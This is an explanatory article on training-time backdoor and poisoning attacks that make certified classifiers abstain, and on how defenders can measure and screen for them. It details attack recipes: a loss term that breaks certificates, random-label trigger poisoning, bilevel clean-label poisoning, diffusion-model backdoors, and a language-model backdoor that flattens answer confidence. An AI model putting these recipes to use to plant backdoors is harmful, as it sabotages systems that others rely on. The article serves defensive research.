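# Defending certified classifiers against training-time attacks that force them to abstain

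## How certified classifiers abstain and what happens next

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might match a photograph to a type of traffic sign or label an app "malware" or "harmless". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples called training data. Small, deliberate changes to an input can cause these networks to misclassify it. A certified classifier adds a second program, the certifier, which tries to prove that no small change to a given input could alter the prediction. The system returns the prediction if the proof succeeds; otherwise it abstains, and a fallback must handle the input.

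Abstaining and sending the input to a fallback protects against people who tamper with inputs, but it creates a new target for people who tamper with training. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, pointed out that such an attacker can make certification fail on chosen inputs without having to invalidate a proof. The fallback then has to handle inputs that nobody planned for it to receive.

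### What a certificate proves

A neural network turns an input x into a list of scores, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The perturbation set S(x) contains every altered version of x that the defender wants to cover, usually everything within a distance ε, the perturbation radius. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits how much each pixel may change, while under the ℓ2 norm it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a radius of 0.1 gives very different guarantees under the two norms.

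A certificate for x is a proof that the prediction stays the same for every x′ in S(x). Testing cannot replace this proof because there are too many inputs to check. For example, MNIST is a standard dataset of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 grey pixels with values between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.05 under the ℓ∞ norm, the perturbation set around one digit contains more than 10^870 images, even if each pixel can take only 256 grey levels. A search can show that the prediction changes by finding one misclassified image among them (an adversarial example), but if it finds none, a better search may still succeed later.

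The proof establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on robust networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note that a confidently wrong prediction can still have a valid certificate. Researchers therefore distinguish several measures. If a system certifies 900 of 1,000 test images and 880 of those 900 predictions are right, its certified robustness is 90%, its certified accuracy is 88% and its abstention rate is 10%.

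The guarantee also depends on the certifier's code. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found bugs in an earlier certifier that an attacker could exploit. By rescaling the weights of an ordinary MNIST model, they made the certifier report 98.42% of 10,000 test images as correct and robust at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. They produced adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. They then built a certifier whose code has a machine-checked proof. This prevents false certificates of this kind but not abstention, because even a correct certifier must abstain when it cannot prove that the network is robust at an input.

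### Certifiers that pass bounds through the network

A bound-based certifier starts from the range of values each input can take and works out, layer by layer, the range for each neuron. Suppose two pixels a and b each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and a neuron computes 2a − b. An attacker who changes the pixels within those ranges can push the neuron no lower than 0.2 (a at 0.4, b at 0.6) and no higher than 0.8 (a at 0.6, b at 0.4). The certifier computes a range for every neuron in the layer, feeds the ranges into the next layer, and ends with a lower and an upper bound on every class's score.

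CROWN and DeepPoly, two of the best-known certifiers of this kind, keep more information than a range. For each neuron, they construct one linear function of the previous layer's values that never exceeds the neuron's true output and another that never falls below it. Lorenz and colleagues explain that the method scales because, with only one lower and one upper linear bound per neuron, the size of the resulting problem grows linearly with the number of neurons.

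The final test is short. The certifier issues a certificate if the lower bound of the predicted class's score exceeds the upper bound of every other class's score. Consider two inputs to a classifier with two classes:

| | Predicted class | Other class | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 4.1 to 6.0 | 1.0 to 3.8 | 4.1 > 3.8 | certified |
| Second input | 1.2 to 3.0 | 0.9 to 2.6 | 1.2 < 2.6 | abstains |

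The second input has tighter bounds than the first. Its ranges are 1.8 and 1.7 wide, compared with 1.9 and 2.8 for the first. The second input still fails because its two scores are too close together, with the midpoints of their ranges only 0.35 apart, compared with 2.65 for the first. The gap between the top score and the runner-up is called the margin, and when it is small, even modest uncertainty can make the ranges overlap.

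### Certifiers that take a vote under noise

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the network's layers. It builds a new classifier out of the old one: add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, classify each noisy copy, and return the class that wins most often. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy lands in the winning class and pB the probability for the runner-up. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, give the ℓ2 radius within which the vote cannot change:

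radius = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It turns 0.99 into 2.33 and 0.01 into −2.33, so with σ = 0.25 an input with those probabilities gets a radius of about 0.58. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 convert to 0.25 and −0.25, and this smaller margin of votes reduces the radius to about 0.06. Both inputs receive the same prediction, but a system that requires a certificate at radius 0.25 answers on the first and abstains on the second.

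The certifier cannot compute pA and pB exactly for a real network, so it draws samples and uses a lower bound for pA and an upper bound for pB. These bounds reduce the radius it can guarantee. If all of 100 noisy copies land in the same class, pA is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.37 at σ = 0.25. If all of 1,000 copies do, the radius rises to about 0.62. Certifying a larger radius therefore takes more computation, and the guarantee always carries a small chance of error.

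The role of the margin is most explicit in Lipschitz-bounded networks. Their designers constrain every layer so that the scores change by at most a known multiple L of the change in the input. Brau and colleagues show that the ℓ2 radius is then at least the margin divided by L√2, a bound that can be computed in a single run of the network. An attacker who wants the certifier to fail can therefore reduce the margin or increase L, which means making the network react more sharply to its input. Either change shrinks the certificate, and neither requires changing the predicted class.

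### Abstaining on inputs that are in fact robust

Most practical certifiers are incomplete. They certify only robust predictions but miss some of them, so a failed proof does not show that a prediction is fragile. For example, let h be a value inside the network that ranges from 1.0 to 3.0, and let the two class scores be h + 0.3 and h. The first class always wins by exactly 0.3. A certifier that tracks only the range of each score computes 1.3 to 3.3 for the first class and 1.0 to 3.0 for the second. Because 1.3 is below 3.0, it cannot prove that the first class wins and must abstain.

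Linear bounds fix this case because they express both scores in terms of the same h, which cancels when the certifier bounds the difference between the scores. They are still loose elsewhere. Most networks use the ReLU function, which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero. If a neuron's input z can range from −1 to 3, the tightest straight line above the ReLU is 0.75(z + 1), and at z = 0 that line allows an output of 0.75 where the true output is zero. This kind of error arises only at neurons whose input could be either negative or positive, and it builds up with depth.

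Complete methods remove the slack by splitting each uncertain neuron into its two cases and treating them separately, which is called branch and bound. With k uncertain neurons there can be 2^k combinations, and the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in the worst case. In practice, a complete certifier also abstains if it hasn't finished by its time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one entrant, SuperSimple, that does no splitting. It searches for an adversarial example, then tries CROWN, then a version of CROWN with optimised bounds, and returns "unknown" if none of these settles the question.

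An abstention can therefore mean either that the prediction is fragile or that the proof was too hard to find, and an outside observer can't tell which. The difference matters for security because the difficulty of a proof depends partly on how the network is written down. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a benchmark called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network into an equivalent one that is harder to certify by making stable neurons unstable. Its makers built it to test certifiers, but it shows that a supplier could in principle raise a model's abstention rate without changing its predictions.

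Ordinary training produces networks that are hard to certify even without an attack. A small MNIST network that Lorenz and colleagues trained in the standard way classified 98.3% of test digits correctly, but their certifier could certify only 3.5% of its predictions at ε = 0.05. The certified share was 94.8% for the same architecture after bound-based training, which uses a certifier's bounds in the training loss.

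### What certifiers can handle in 2025 and 2026

The annual VNN-COMP contest is the best public measure of bound-based certifiers, since the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. The winner in 2025 was α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound. The results that Kaulen and colleagues report for it on four image benchmarks look like this:

| Benchmark | Parameters in the network | Cases | Proved robust | Adversarial example found | Undecided |
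|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Finding an adversarial example counts as solving a case in the contest, so the tool's official rate on CIFAR-100 is 64.5%. A deployed system would abstain on the 29 inputs with adversarial examples as well as the 71 undecided ones, or half of the total. The abstention rate would probably be lower on unfiltered images, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, had removed the images that plain CROWN could certify. The VGG16 result overstates the tool's ability, because some of its 18 cases allow changes to only one pixel. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026 against twelve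 other tools, and Ladner and colleagues list CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks of the same size as the year before.

Much larger networks can be certified if they are designed for it. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz-bounded networks with one and two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, the two-billion-parameter version reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, and a second one, trained for larger changes, reached 22.4% at radius 1. These results are the best for this type of network but still modest. A radius of 36/255, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each colour value by less than a tenth of one of its 255 steps. Even so, up to 59% of the images would go to the fallback, or somewhat fewer because the model also certifies some wrong answers. Certified accuracy is higher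 on easier datasets. On CIFAR-10, with extra synthetic training data, a LipNeXt network of 512 million parameters reached 81.7% at radius 36/255.

Smoothing works with any network design, but it is limited by the number of noisy copies it has to classify. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and raises certified accuracy. However, the certificate then depends on how closely the approximation matches the real network.

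### Certifying before deployment and certifying live predictions

Developers can run a certifier before or after deploying a model. In offline certification, the developer certifies predictions on a held-out test set before deployment and reports the share that succeeded. The deployed model then answers every input without a certifier. In online certification, the certifier checks each live prediction as the model makes it. Only online certification allows abstention, because offline certification involves no live answer to withhold.

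Tampering affects offline and online certification differently. An offline figure is an average, and it carries over to live inputs only if they resemble the test set. If an attacker can make live inputs behave differently, the figure no longer applies, but the model keeps answering and nobody notices. Online certification avoids this problem because every answer the system returns has its own proof, but the system may return too few answers. A defender who measured 95% certified robustness offline will expect the system to abstain on about one input in twenty and will size the fallback to match.

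Only fast certifiers can work online. The contest allowed 100 seconds per image on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, which may suit an app store but is too slow for a moving car. Lipschitz-bounded networks have a clear speed advantage. Tobler and colleagues' certifier does its slow computation once, finding for each pair of classes a limit on how fast the difference between their scores can change. For each live output, it then only checks that the top-scoring class leads every other class by more than ε times the limit for that pair.

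### The fallback, and how an attacker reaches it

The fallback depends on the application. Lorenz and colleagues sort the options by what they give up. A simpler and more robust model, a set of hand-written rules or a fixed default answer keeps the system running but gives worse answers. Refusing to act, as when a login system denies access or a vehicle stops, preserves the quality of the answers but reduces availability. The system can also preserve quality by handing the input to a slower, more precise certifier or to a person, who takes seconds to do what a network does in milliseconds. This also reduces availability, because the operator has limited time and money.

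Two of their scenarios show how an attacker might exploit this. A self-driving car prompts its driver to take over when it cannot certify its reading of a traffic sign, so a sign that always makes it abstain disables self-driving at that spot. An app store sends uncertified malware verdicts to human reviewers, so harmless-looking code that always causes abstention could overwhelm the reviewers with updates if placed in a popular software library.

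To get that kind of control, the attacker tampers with the model before deployment. In a direct attack, the attacker controls the training process and supplies the finished model, which is plausible wherever companies buy trained models from suppliers. In an indirect attack, the attacker can only add samples to the training data, for instance by posting them online where the victim will collect them. In both cases, the attacker often wants to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour learned during training that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be as simple as a small white square in the corner of an image or a sticker on a traffic sign.

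The backdoors of Lorenz and colleagues leave the model without a margin large enough to certify. The predicted class hardly matters, whereas a conventional backdoor makes the model predict a class the attacker chose. Mehra and colleagues shrank the certificates of an entire class without using a trigger, by adding poisoned samples with correct labels and changes too small to notice. Attacks that use a trigger are harder to catch in evaluation, however, because the defender's test set contains no triggers. Accuracy, certified robustness and the expected abstention rate can all look normal.

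## The attacks that raise abstention, and how to tell whether a defence works

For such an attack to stay hidden, the model's predictions must still be certified on clean inputs and lose certification only when the trigger appears. Lorenz and colleagues found two ways to do this, one for a direct attack and one for an indirect attack.

### A loss term that breaks the certificate

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the ones the trainer asked for. In the direct attack, the attacker writes the loss, and Lorenz and colleagues built theirs from three terms. One rewards correct predictions on clean images. Another, borrowed from a bound-based training method called CROWN-IBP, rewards wide gaps between the score bounds on clean images, so that these images stay easy to certify. The attacker computes the last term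 on images that carry the trigger:

backdoor loss = max(0, min over i ≠ y of (lower bound on y's score − upper bound on i's score))

In this formula, y is the correct class and i runs over all the others. An input is certified only if all these differences are positive, so the loss uses the smallest. In the two-class example from the previous section, assuming the predicted class is correct for both inputs, the first input has a difference of 4.1 − 3.8 = 0.3. Its loss is therefore 0.3, and training adjusts the weights until the two ranges overlap. The second has a difference of 1.2 − 2.6 = −1.4. Certification already fails for this input, so the outer maximum sets its loss to zero. Without this floor, training could reduce the loss without limit and would diverge.

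The backdoor loss reaches zero quickly, so the attacker can give it a heavy weight without harming the other two goals. Lorenz and colleagues computed it at half the perturbation radius, which they found helped the effect carry over to new images. On MNIST digits at ε = 0.05, the attacked model certified 94.4% of clean images, compared with 94.8% for an unattacked one, but only 20.5% of triggered images.

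Those remaining certificates may arise because the loss is zero as soon as the correct class is no longer provably ahead, even if the model robustly predicts a wrong class. The certifier then issues a certificate for that wrong class. Consistent with this, the attacked models' average accuracy on triggered digits was only 46.9%.

Lorenz and colleagues also tried a version with a fourth term, which rewards correct predictions on triggered images. They added it to make the backdoor harder to detect, but it also closes the loophole. This version classified 98.6% of triggered digits correctly, the same as without an attack. It certified 95.7% of them at ε = 0.01, 7.8% at ε = 0.03 and none at ε = 0.05. A defender who obtained triggered images and checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong.

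### Poisoning with random labels

An attacker who cannot change the loss can use the indirect attack, which changes the data instead. The attacker copies some clean images, adds the trigger to each copy, gives it a label drawn at random from all the classes, and places the copies where the victim will collect them. The victim then trains as usual.

In a conventional backdoor attack, all the triggered images carry the same wrong label, so the network learns to predict that class whenever the trigger appears. Random labels give it no such rule to learn. The usual training loss for one image is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the image's label. Suppose there are ten classes and the network gives 91% to one class and 1% to each of the others. Its average loss on randomly labelled images is about 4.15. If it gives every class 10%, the average loss falls to 2.30, the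 lowest it can reach on such images without memorising them. Equal probabilities require equal scores, so training pushes the margin that a certifier needs towards zero on triggered inputs.

The experiments used MNIST and GTSRB, a German benchmark with 43 kinds of traffic sign. The trigger was a white patch of 4 × 4 pixels in the upper left corner. The poison ratio was 1%, or about 600 extra images for MNIST's 60,000. Lorenz and colleagues trained a network with four fully connected layers on the digits and a small convolutional network on the signs, then certified both with a tool based on CROWN. The table gives certified robustness in per cent, with the four-term direct attack for comparison:

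| Model | ε | Clean inputs | Triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training, no attack | 0.02 | 87.5 | 88.3 |
| Digits, ordinary training, 1% poison | 0.02 | 86.6 | 15.6 |
| Digits, direct attack with four terms | 0.03 | 95.7 | 7.8 |
| Digits, direct attack with four terms | 0.05 | 94.1 | 0.0 |
| Traffic signs, ordinary training, no attack | 0.005 | 46.7 | 47.3 |
| Traffic signs, ordinary training, 1% poison | 0.005 | 38.4 | 13.1 |

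The white patch does no harm to unattacked models. After poisoning, the same patch raises the abstention rate on digits from about 12% to 84%. The result doesn't depend on one certifier, since DeepPoly certified 15.9% of triggered digits on the same poisoned model.

At this radius, the attack lowers the score by less than one percentage point on clean digits but by about eight on clean traffic signs. A defender could notice the larger drop by comparing the result with that of an unpoisoned model, but most defenders don't have one and would probably assume that 38.4% is normal for a difficult dataset.

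The effect was smaller on a larger network with six convolutional layers. At ε = 0.005, certification succeeded on 20% of clean signs and 10% of triggered ones. The certifier could prove very little about a network of that size, so the attacker had few certificates to remove.

### Two inconsistencies in the published figures

Lorenz and colleagues also varied the poison ratio, again with ordinary training on digits at ε = 0.02. Poisoning 0.5% of the data reduced certified robustness on triggered inputs from 88.3% to 8.9%. At 1% it fell to 3.5%, and larger ratios changed little. Their main experiment, in what appears to be the same setting, left 15.6% at a ratio of 1%. The tables include no measure of spread across repeated runs, so chance variation between trainings is a plausible cause of the difference. The attack is severe in either case, but a defence that appears to recover twelve points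 on a single model could owe the whole gain to this variation.

The other inconsistency is in the abstract of the 2021 version, where Lorenz and colleagues wrote that poisoning 1% of the data reduced certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points. Their tables show a drop of that size only for the direct attack with four terms, from 94.8% to zero at ε = 0.05. The largest drop from poisoning in those tables is 77 points. Even in the poison-ratio experiment, where certified robustness fell to 3.5%, the drop was only about 85 points.

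The abstract of the final version of *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2023) instead states that poisoning 1% of the training data can make a model unavailable for up to 100% of inputs. In the experiments, abstention on triggered digits did reach 100% at ε = 0.04 and 0.05 after ordinary training on poisoned data. But at ε = 0.05, an ordinary model already abstained on 96% of those digits before poisoning, so the attack raised abstention by only 4 percentage points. The rise from 12% to 84% at ε = 0.02 better shows the attack's effect.

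### Shrinking the certificates of a whole class

Mehra and colleagues attacked randomised smoothing with correctly labelled poison. The attacker picks a class, such as ships, and slightly changes training images of that class to reduce the average certified radius on new, untouched images of ships.

Choosing these changes is difficult because they take effect only after the victim has trained on them. Mehra and colleagues therefore wrote the attack as a two-level optimisation, with the victim's training inside the attacker's problem:

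- Outer level: choose the poisoned images u to minimise the average certified radius of the target class under the weights θ*.
- Inner level: θ* are the weights that minimise the victim's training loss on the clean data and u together.

The attacker starts with unaltered images, trains a model on them for a while, and measures the average certified radius on separate images of the target class. The attacker then estimates how a small change to each poisoned pixel would alter the trained weights and, through them, the radius, adjusts the pixels to shrink the radius, and repeats the cycle. No pixel may change by more than 0.1 on MNIST or 0.03 on CIFAR-10. A majority vote jumps from one class to another, so it has no slope for the optimiser to follow. Mehra and colleagues therefore replaced the vote with the average of the class probabilities over the noisy copies, which changes smoothly.

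They also solved a one-dimensional case exactly, which shows why correctly labelled images can do damage. Suppose one class has training points centred on −1, the other has equally many centred on 1, and the victim fits a straight line by least squares. The boundary falls at the mean of all the points, which is 0, so a test point at −1 has a certified radius of 1. The attacker moves every training point of the first class 0.3 further from the boundary. This shifts the mean, and therefore the boundary, to −0.15. The test point is still at −1, so its radius shrinks to 0.85. In this model, poisoning half of the class has the same effect as poisoning all of it with changes half as large. A screening step that removes some of the poison would therefore reduce the damage in proportion.

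Neural networks were far more fragile than the linear example. With noise of σ = 0.25 and training on noisy images, the average certified radius for ships in CIFAR-10 fell from 0.52 to 0.06. The smoothed model had classified 86% of ships correctly with some certificate, and this share fell to 27%. With an average radius of 0.06, a system that required a radius of 0.25 could return a certified correct answer for at most about 24% of ships. Two stronger training methods reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

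These predictions really had become fragile. Mehra and colleagues searched for adversarial examples against the poisoned model and needed an average ℓ2 change of only 0.13, compared with 1.75 before the attack, so a slower, more precise certifier could not have recovered many of the lost certificates. It is less clear whether the direct attack of Lorenz and colleagues makes predictions fragile. Their loss acts on the certifier's bounds, so training could reduce it by loosening the bounds while the predictions stay stable. They tested a second certifier only on the poisoned models and did not report a search for adversarial examples on triggered inputs.

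Because this attack uses no trigger, its effect shows up on the defender's own test set, but the defender has to measure each class separately because an overall average can hide it. If ten equally common classes each have an average certified radius of 0.52 and one falls to 0.06, the overall average falls only to about 0.47.

### When the owner of the model causes the abstentions

The people who train and run a classifier may themselves want it to abstain on some users. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that wants to turn away a certain group without openly rejecting anyone. Its model marks its predictions for these applicants as "uncertain", which sends them to a slow review that many will abandon, so the lender's record shows few outright refusals.

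The Mirage attack works on classifiers that abstain when their highest class probability is too low, and it involves no certifier. The model's owner chooses a region of inputs, such as all applicants with a certain occupation. Training proceeds as usual outside the region, but inside it the loss pulls the model's probabilities towards a nearly flat target. With C classes and a small bias b, the target gives the correct class a probability of b + (1 − b)/C and every other class (1 − b)/C. If there are ten classes and b is 0.2, the correct class gets 28% and the others 8% each. The correct class is still the most probable, so an accuracy audit would not reveal the attack, but the model's confidence is low enough that it abstains.

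A certifier would probably abstain in such a region as well, although nobody appears to have tested this. For a model that puts 99% on the correct class and spreads the rest evenly over nine others, the margin between the top two logits is about 6.8. If the top two classes get 28% and 8% instead, the margin is about 1.25. The certified radius would therefore shrink considerably unless the network also became much less sensitive to its inputs.

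Rabanser and colleagues also proved that an owner can always build such a network. Given any feed-forward network and a box-shaped region of inputs, the owner can add neurons that detect the region and raise chosen scores by fixed amounts inside it, without changing any output outside it. A cryptographic proof that the owner ran the declared model therefore offers no protection, because the tampering is part of that model. The researchers propose an audit that compares the model's confidence with its actual accuracy on reference data.

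Mirage differs from the attacks of Lorenz and colleagues in who must defend against it. A company that buys a model or collects data can respond to their attacks by screening, retraining and testing. In Mirage, the model's owner is the attacker, so the defender is a regulator or customer who may never see the weights.

### Later attacks on neighbouring components

Work since 2024 has mostly targeted parts of the system other than the certified classifier. Some smoothing systems pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, before classifying it. Training such a model is expensive, so many users download one. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* that an attacker can put the backdoor in the diffusion model. The attacker first searches for a pattern that, when blended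 into an image, makes a substitute classifier predict the attacker's chosen class. The attacker then trains the diffusion model to preserve this pattern when it removes the noise. The attack reduced certified accuracy by over 40% on images containing the pattern and had little effect on clean images.

The victim's classifier and its training data can be clean in this case, so screening the data and inspecting the classifier would both miss the attack. The pattern also pushes the noisy copies towards one wrong class, and if enough of them land there, the system returns a wrong answer with a certificate. A fall in certified accuracy can therefore include certified errors as well as abstentions. Li and colleagues also describe a version for an attacker who can only contaminate the data that the victim uses to fine-tune a clean diffusion model.

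Language models have a similar weakness. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) presents a backdoor for models that answer multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contains the trigger, the model's probabilities become nearly equal across the options, but its original answer remains slightly more probable than the others. The method closely resembles the four-term direct attack, in that one part of the loss flattens the probabilities and another preserves the answer. The experiment involved no certifier, so it provides evidence only about confidence.

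Other attackers alter inputs at run time instead of interfering with training. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that such changes can make certified networks reject inputs they would otherwise have classified correctly. An attacker can even have a financial interest in the fallback that handles rejected inputs. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes an attacker who steers queries to an associated expert to increase that expert's earnings.

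### What a defender has to measure

A defence works if the model treats triggered inputs about as well as an unattacked model would, and if clean inputs don't pay for it. Establishing this takes four sets of measurements:

1. the abstention rate on triggered inputs
2. certified accuracy on triggered inputs
3. both figures on clean inputs
4. all of these again, with an attacker who knows the defence.

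The abstention rate means little without a baseline from an unattacked model trained in the same way. At ε = 0.05, an unpoisoned digit model already abstains on 96% of triggered inputs, so neither an attack nor a defence can make much difference. The tester should choose a radius at which the unattacked model certifies most inputs, and should repeat the training several times because results vary between runs. Across five trainings by Mehra and colleagues, the radius for poisoned digits averaged 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.10.

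Evaluations also have to count rejected inputs as abstentions. A filter that detects the trigger and rejects the input stops a conventional backdoor attack, because that attacker wants a wrong answer. If the attacker instead wants to disable the classifier, the same rejection achieves the attacker's goal, since the input still goes to the fallback.

A defence can have a low abstention rate and still fail if the certified answers are wrong. For example, a classifier that gives every input the same label never needs to abstain. Lorenz and colleagues saw something similar when they applied the indirect attack to models with bound-based training. At ε = 0.05 the certifier certified 93.6% of triggered digits, but accuracy on triggered digits averaged only 8.8% across the radii they tested.

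Older results often give accuracy and certified robustness separately, but these two figures still bound certified accuracy. It is at most the lower of the two and at least their sum minus 100%. For the four-term direct attack at ε = 0.03, with 98.6% accuracy and 7.8% certified robustness, certified accuracy is between 6.4% and 7.8%.

These figures also depend on the certifier's code. One of the bugs Tobler and colleagues found could produce false certificates even after the victim had robustly trained the model, provided the attacker had chosen the model's initial weights. A tester using that certifier might count these false certificates in a defence's favour. Testers can check for false certificates with little compute by searching for adversarial examples around a sample of the certified inputs.

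The clean figures show how much the defence reduces normal performance. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports a large loss of this kind in a related field. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers, with a guarantee that the set contains the right one in, say, 90% of cases. The study examined a system that used these sets to decide when a model could act alone and when to escalate the item. Adversarial pressure on the model broke the guarantee, and recalibrating the system on data collected under pressure restored coverage to 90.0%. But the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, and the model acted alone on 3.6% of items, compared with 44.6% under the original calibration without pressure. The repair restored the guarantee but gave up most of the automation, and a defence for certified classifiers could fail in the same way if it made the model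 more cautious about everything. The tester should therefore report clean results for each class, which would also expose an attack like that of Mehra and colleagues.

The hardest requirement is to repeat the measurements against an attacker who has studied the defence. Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing backdoor defences against an attacker who made no attempt to evade them, and none solved the problem. Even if one had, it would have passed only a minimum test. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) reports a defence that defeated the strongest clean-label attacks available. However, it concludes that researchers had studied those attacks in settings too favourable to the attacker, and it calls for worst-case attackers who could remain effective under the new defence.

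The existing attacks are easy to adapt, at least in principle. If the defender retrains the model in a special way, the attacker can include that procedure in the inner level of the two-level optimisation. If the defender inspects finished models with a detector, a direct attacker can add the detector's score to the loss, just as Lorenz and colleagues added a term for accuracy. An indirect attacker can change the trigger or use labels that are less obviously random. Nobody can try every variation, so a fair test needs a clear account of what the attacker controlled, how many samples they could add and how much computation they used. Mehra and colleagues did not attempt ImageNet because the two-level optimisation required too much computation. If a defence survives on a dataset of that size, the attacker may only have lacked the computation to break it.

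## Screening the training data

In an indirect attack, the poison has to enter the training set, so the defender can look for it there. Screening offers no protection against a direct attack, because the victim may never see the data. Lorenz and colleagues tested three defences, all of which worked on the trained model, and did not test any data filters. Most of the evidence on screening comes from conventional backdoors, where all the poisoned samples share one wrong label, and it only partly applies to attacks that use random labels.

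### Checking where samples came from

A provenance check takes the least computation of any filter because it needs no model. The defender records who supplied each sample and when, and leaves out sources that nobody can vouch for. If a dataset has a known publisher, the defender can also compute a cryptographic hash of each file and compare it with the publisher's hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes with any edit, so the comparison reveals tampering after publication, but not poison that was already in the file.

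The check fails if the poison arrives through a source the defender trusts. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, note that injecting data can be as easy as creating a new user account. Large, reputable sources are also open to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common dataset for training language models.

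Provenance records also let the defender test a suspicious source by training one model with its data and one without, then comparing them. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) argue in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that defences that judge data by its effect on performance require too much retraining for neural networks, and miss backdoors because the defender has no test data with the trigger.

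The second objection is weaker for attacks on certification if the defender compares certified robustness as well as accuracy. This could reveal the eight-point drop that Lorenz and colleagues measured on clean traffic signs, but probably not the much smaller drop on digits. The attack of Mehra and colleagues needs no trigger, so it should be easy to trace if all the poison came from one source. These are inferences from published figures, not results of a tested defence.

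### Checking the labels

Label-error detection looks for samples whose labels do not match their content. The defender splits the data into five parts, for example, trains a model on four of them and uses it to classify the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every sample a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. The defender flags the samples whose given label received a low probability, then deletes them or has a person check them. The method works only if the poisoned samples have wrong labels and the model can recognise their true class.

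Poisoning with random labels meets the first condition. With ten classes, a random label is correct one time in ten, so at a 1% poisoning rate on MNIST, about 540 of the 600 poisoned samples have wrong labels.

Removing half of the poison is not enough, because it leaves 300 samples, a ratio of 0.5%, at which the attack still removed most certificates from triggered digits. To get below this ratio, a label check has to catch more than 300 of the 540 wrong labels, or 56%. The required share rises with the amount of poison. With 3,000 poisoned samples, the defender would have to remove more than 90% to leave fewer than 300.

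Getting below 0.5% does not make the model safe, because Lorenz and colleagues state no result for a smaller ratio. The number of samples left is also only part of the answer, since a label check changes the mix of labels in the poison that remains:

| Wrong labels caught | Wrong labels left | All poison left | Poison ratio | Share of remaining poison with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 540 | 600 | 1.0% | 10% |
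| 50% | 270 | 330 | 0.55% | 18% |
| 90% | 54 | 114 | 0.19% | 53% |
| 99% | about 5 | about 65 | 0.11% | 92% |

This mix matters because the attack relies on labels being spread evenly across the classes. If the defender catches 90% of the wrong labels, the correct class appears on 53% of the remaining triggered samples and each other class on about 5%. A network that matched these frequencies would score the correct class about 2.3 above the others, instead of scoring them all equally. A perfect check would leave 60 triggered digits with correct labels, which would teach the network to ignore the trigger. A label check may therefore help more than one would expect from its catch rate. Whether a margin of 2.3 is enough for a certificate depends on how sharply the network's scores change with its input, so someone would have to train on the remaining samples and measure the abstention rate.

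This calculation assumes that the screening model classifies triggered digits correctly, but that model also trains on the poisoned data. The poisoned models of Lorenz and colleagues classified only 29.3% of triggered digits correctly. Because the attacker drew the labels at random, about 90% of them would differ from such a model's predictions, so the check would still flag about 540 samples. However, some of those would be correctly labelled, and about 42 of the 60 samples left would have wrong labels. A stricter check that flags a sample only when the model is confident of a different class could miss far more wrong labels, because the attack leaves the model with low confidence in every class.

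The check also flags clean samples. The poisoned models classified 98.4% of clean digits correctly, so flagging every disagreement would pick out roughly 960 clean digits along with the 540 poisoned ones. A person could look through 1,500 images in an afternoon and would probably notice that a third of them have a white square in the same corner. Traffic signs are harder to screen. The models classified 91.4% of clean signs correctly, so the check would flag about 860 of every 10,000 clean signs and only 98 poisoned ones. Deleting all the flagged signs without review would remove many of the difficult examples the model most needs to learn from.

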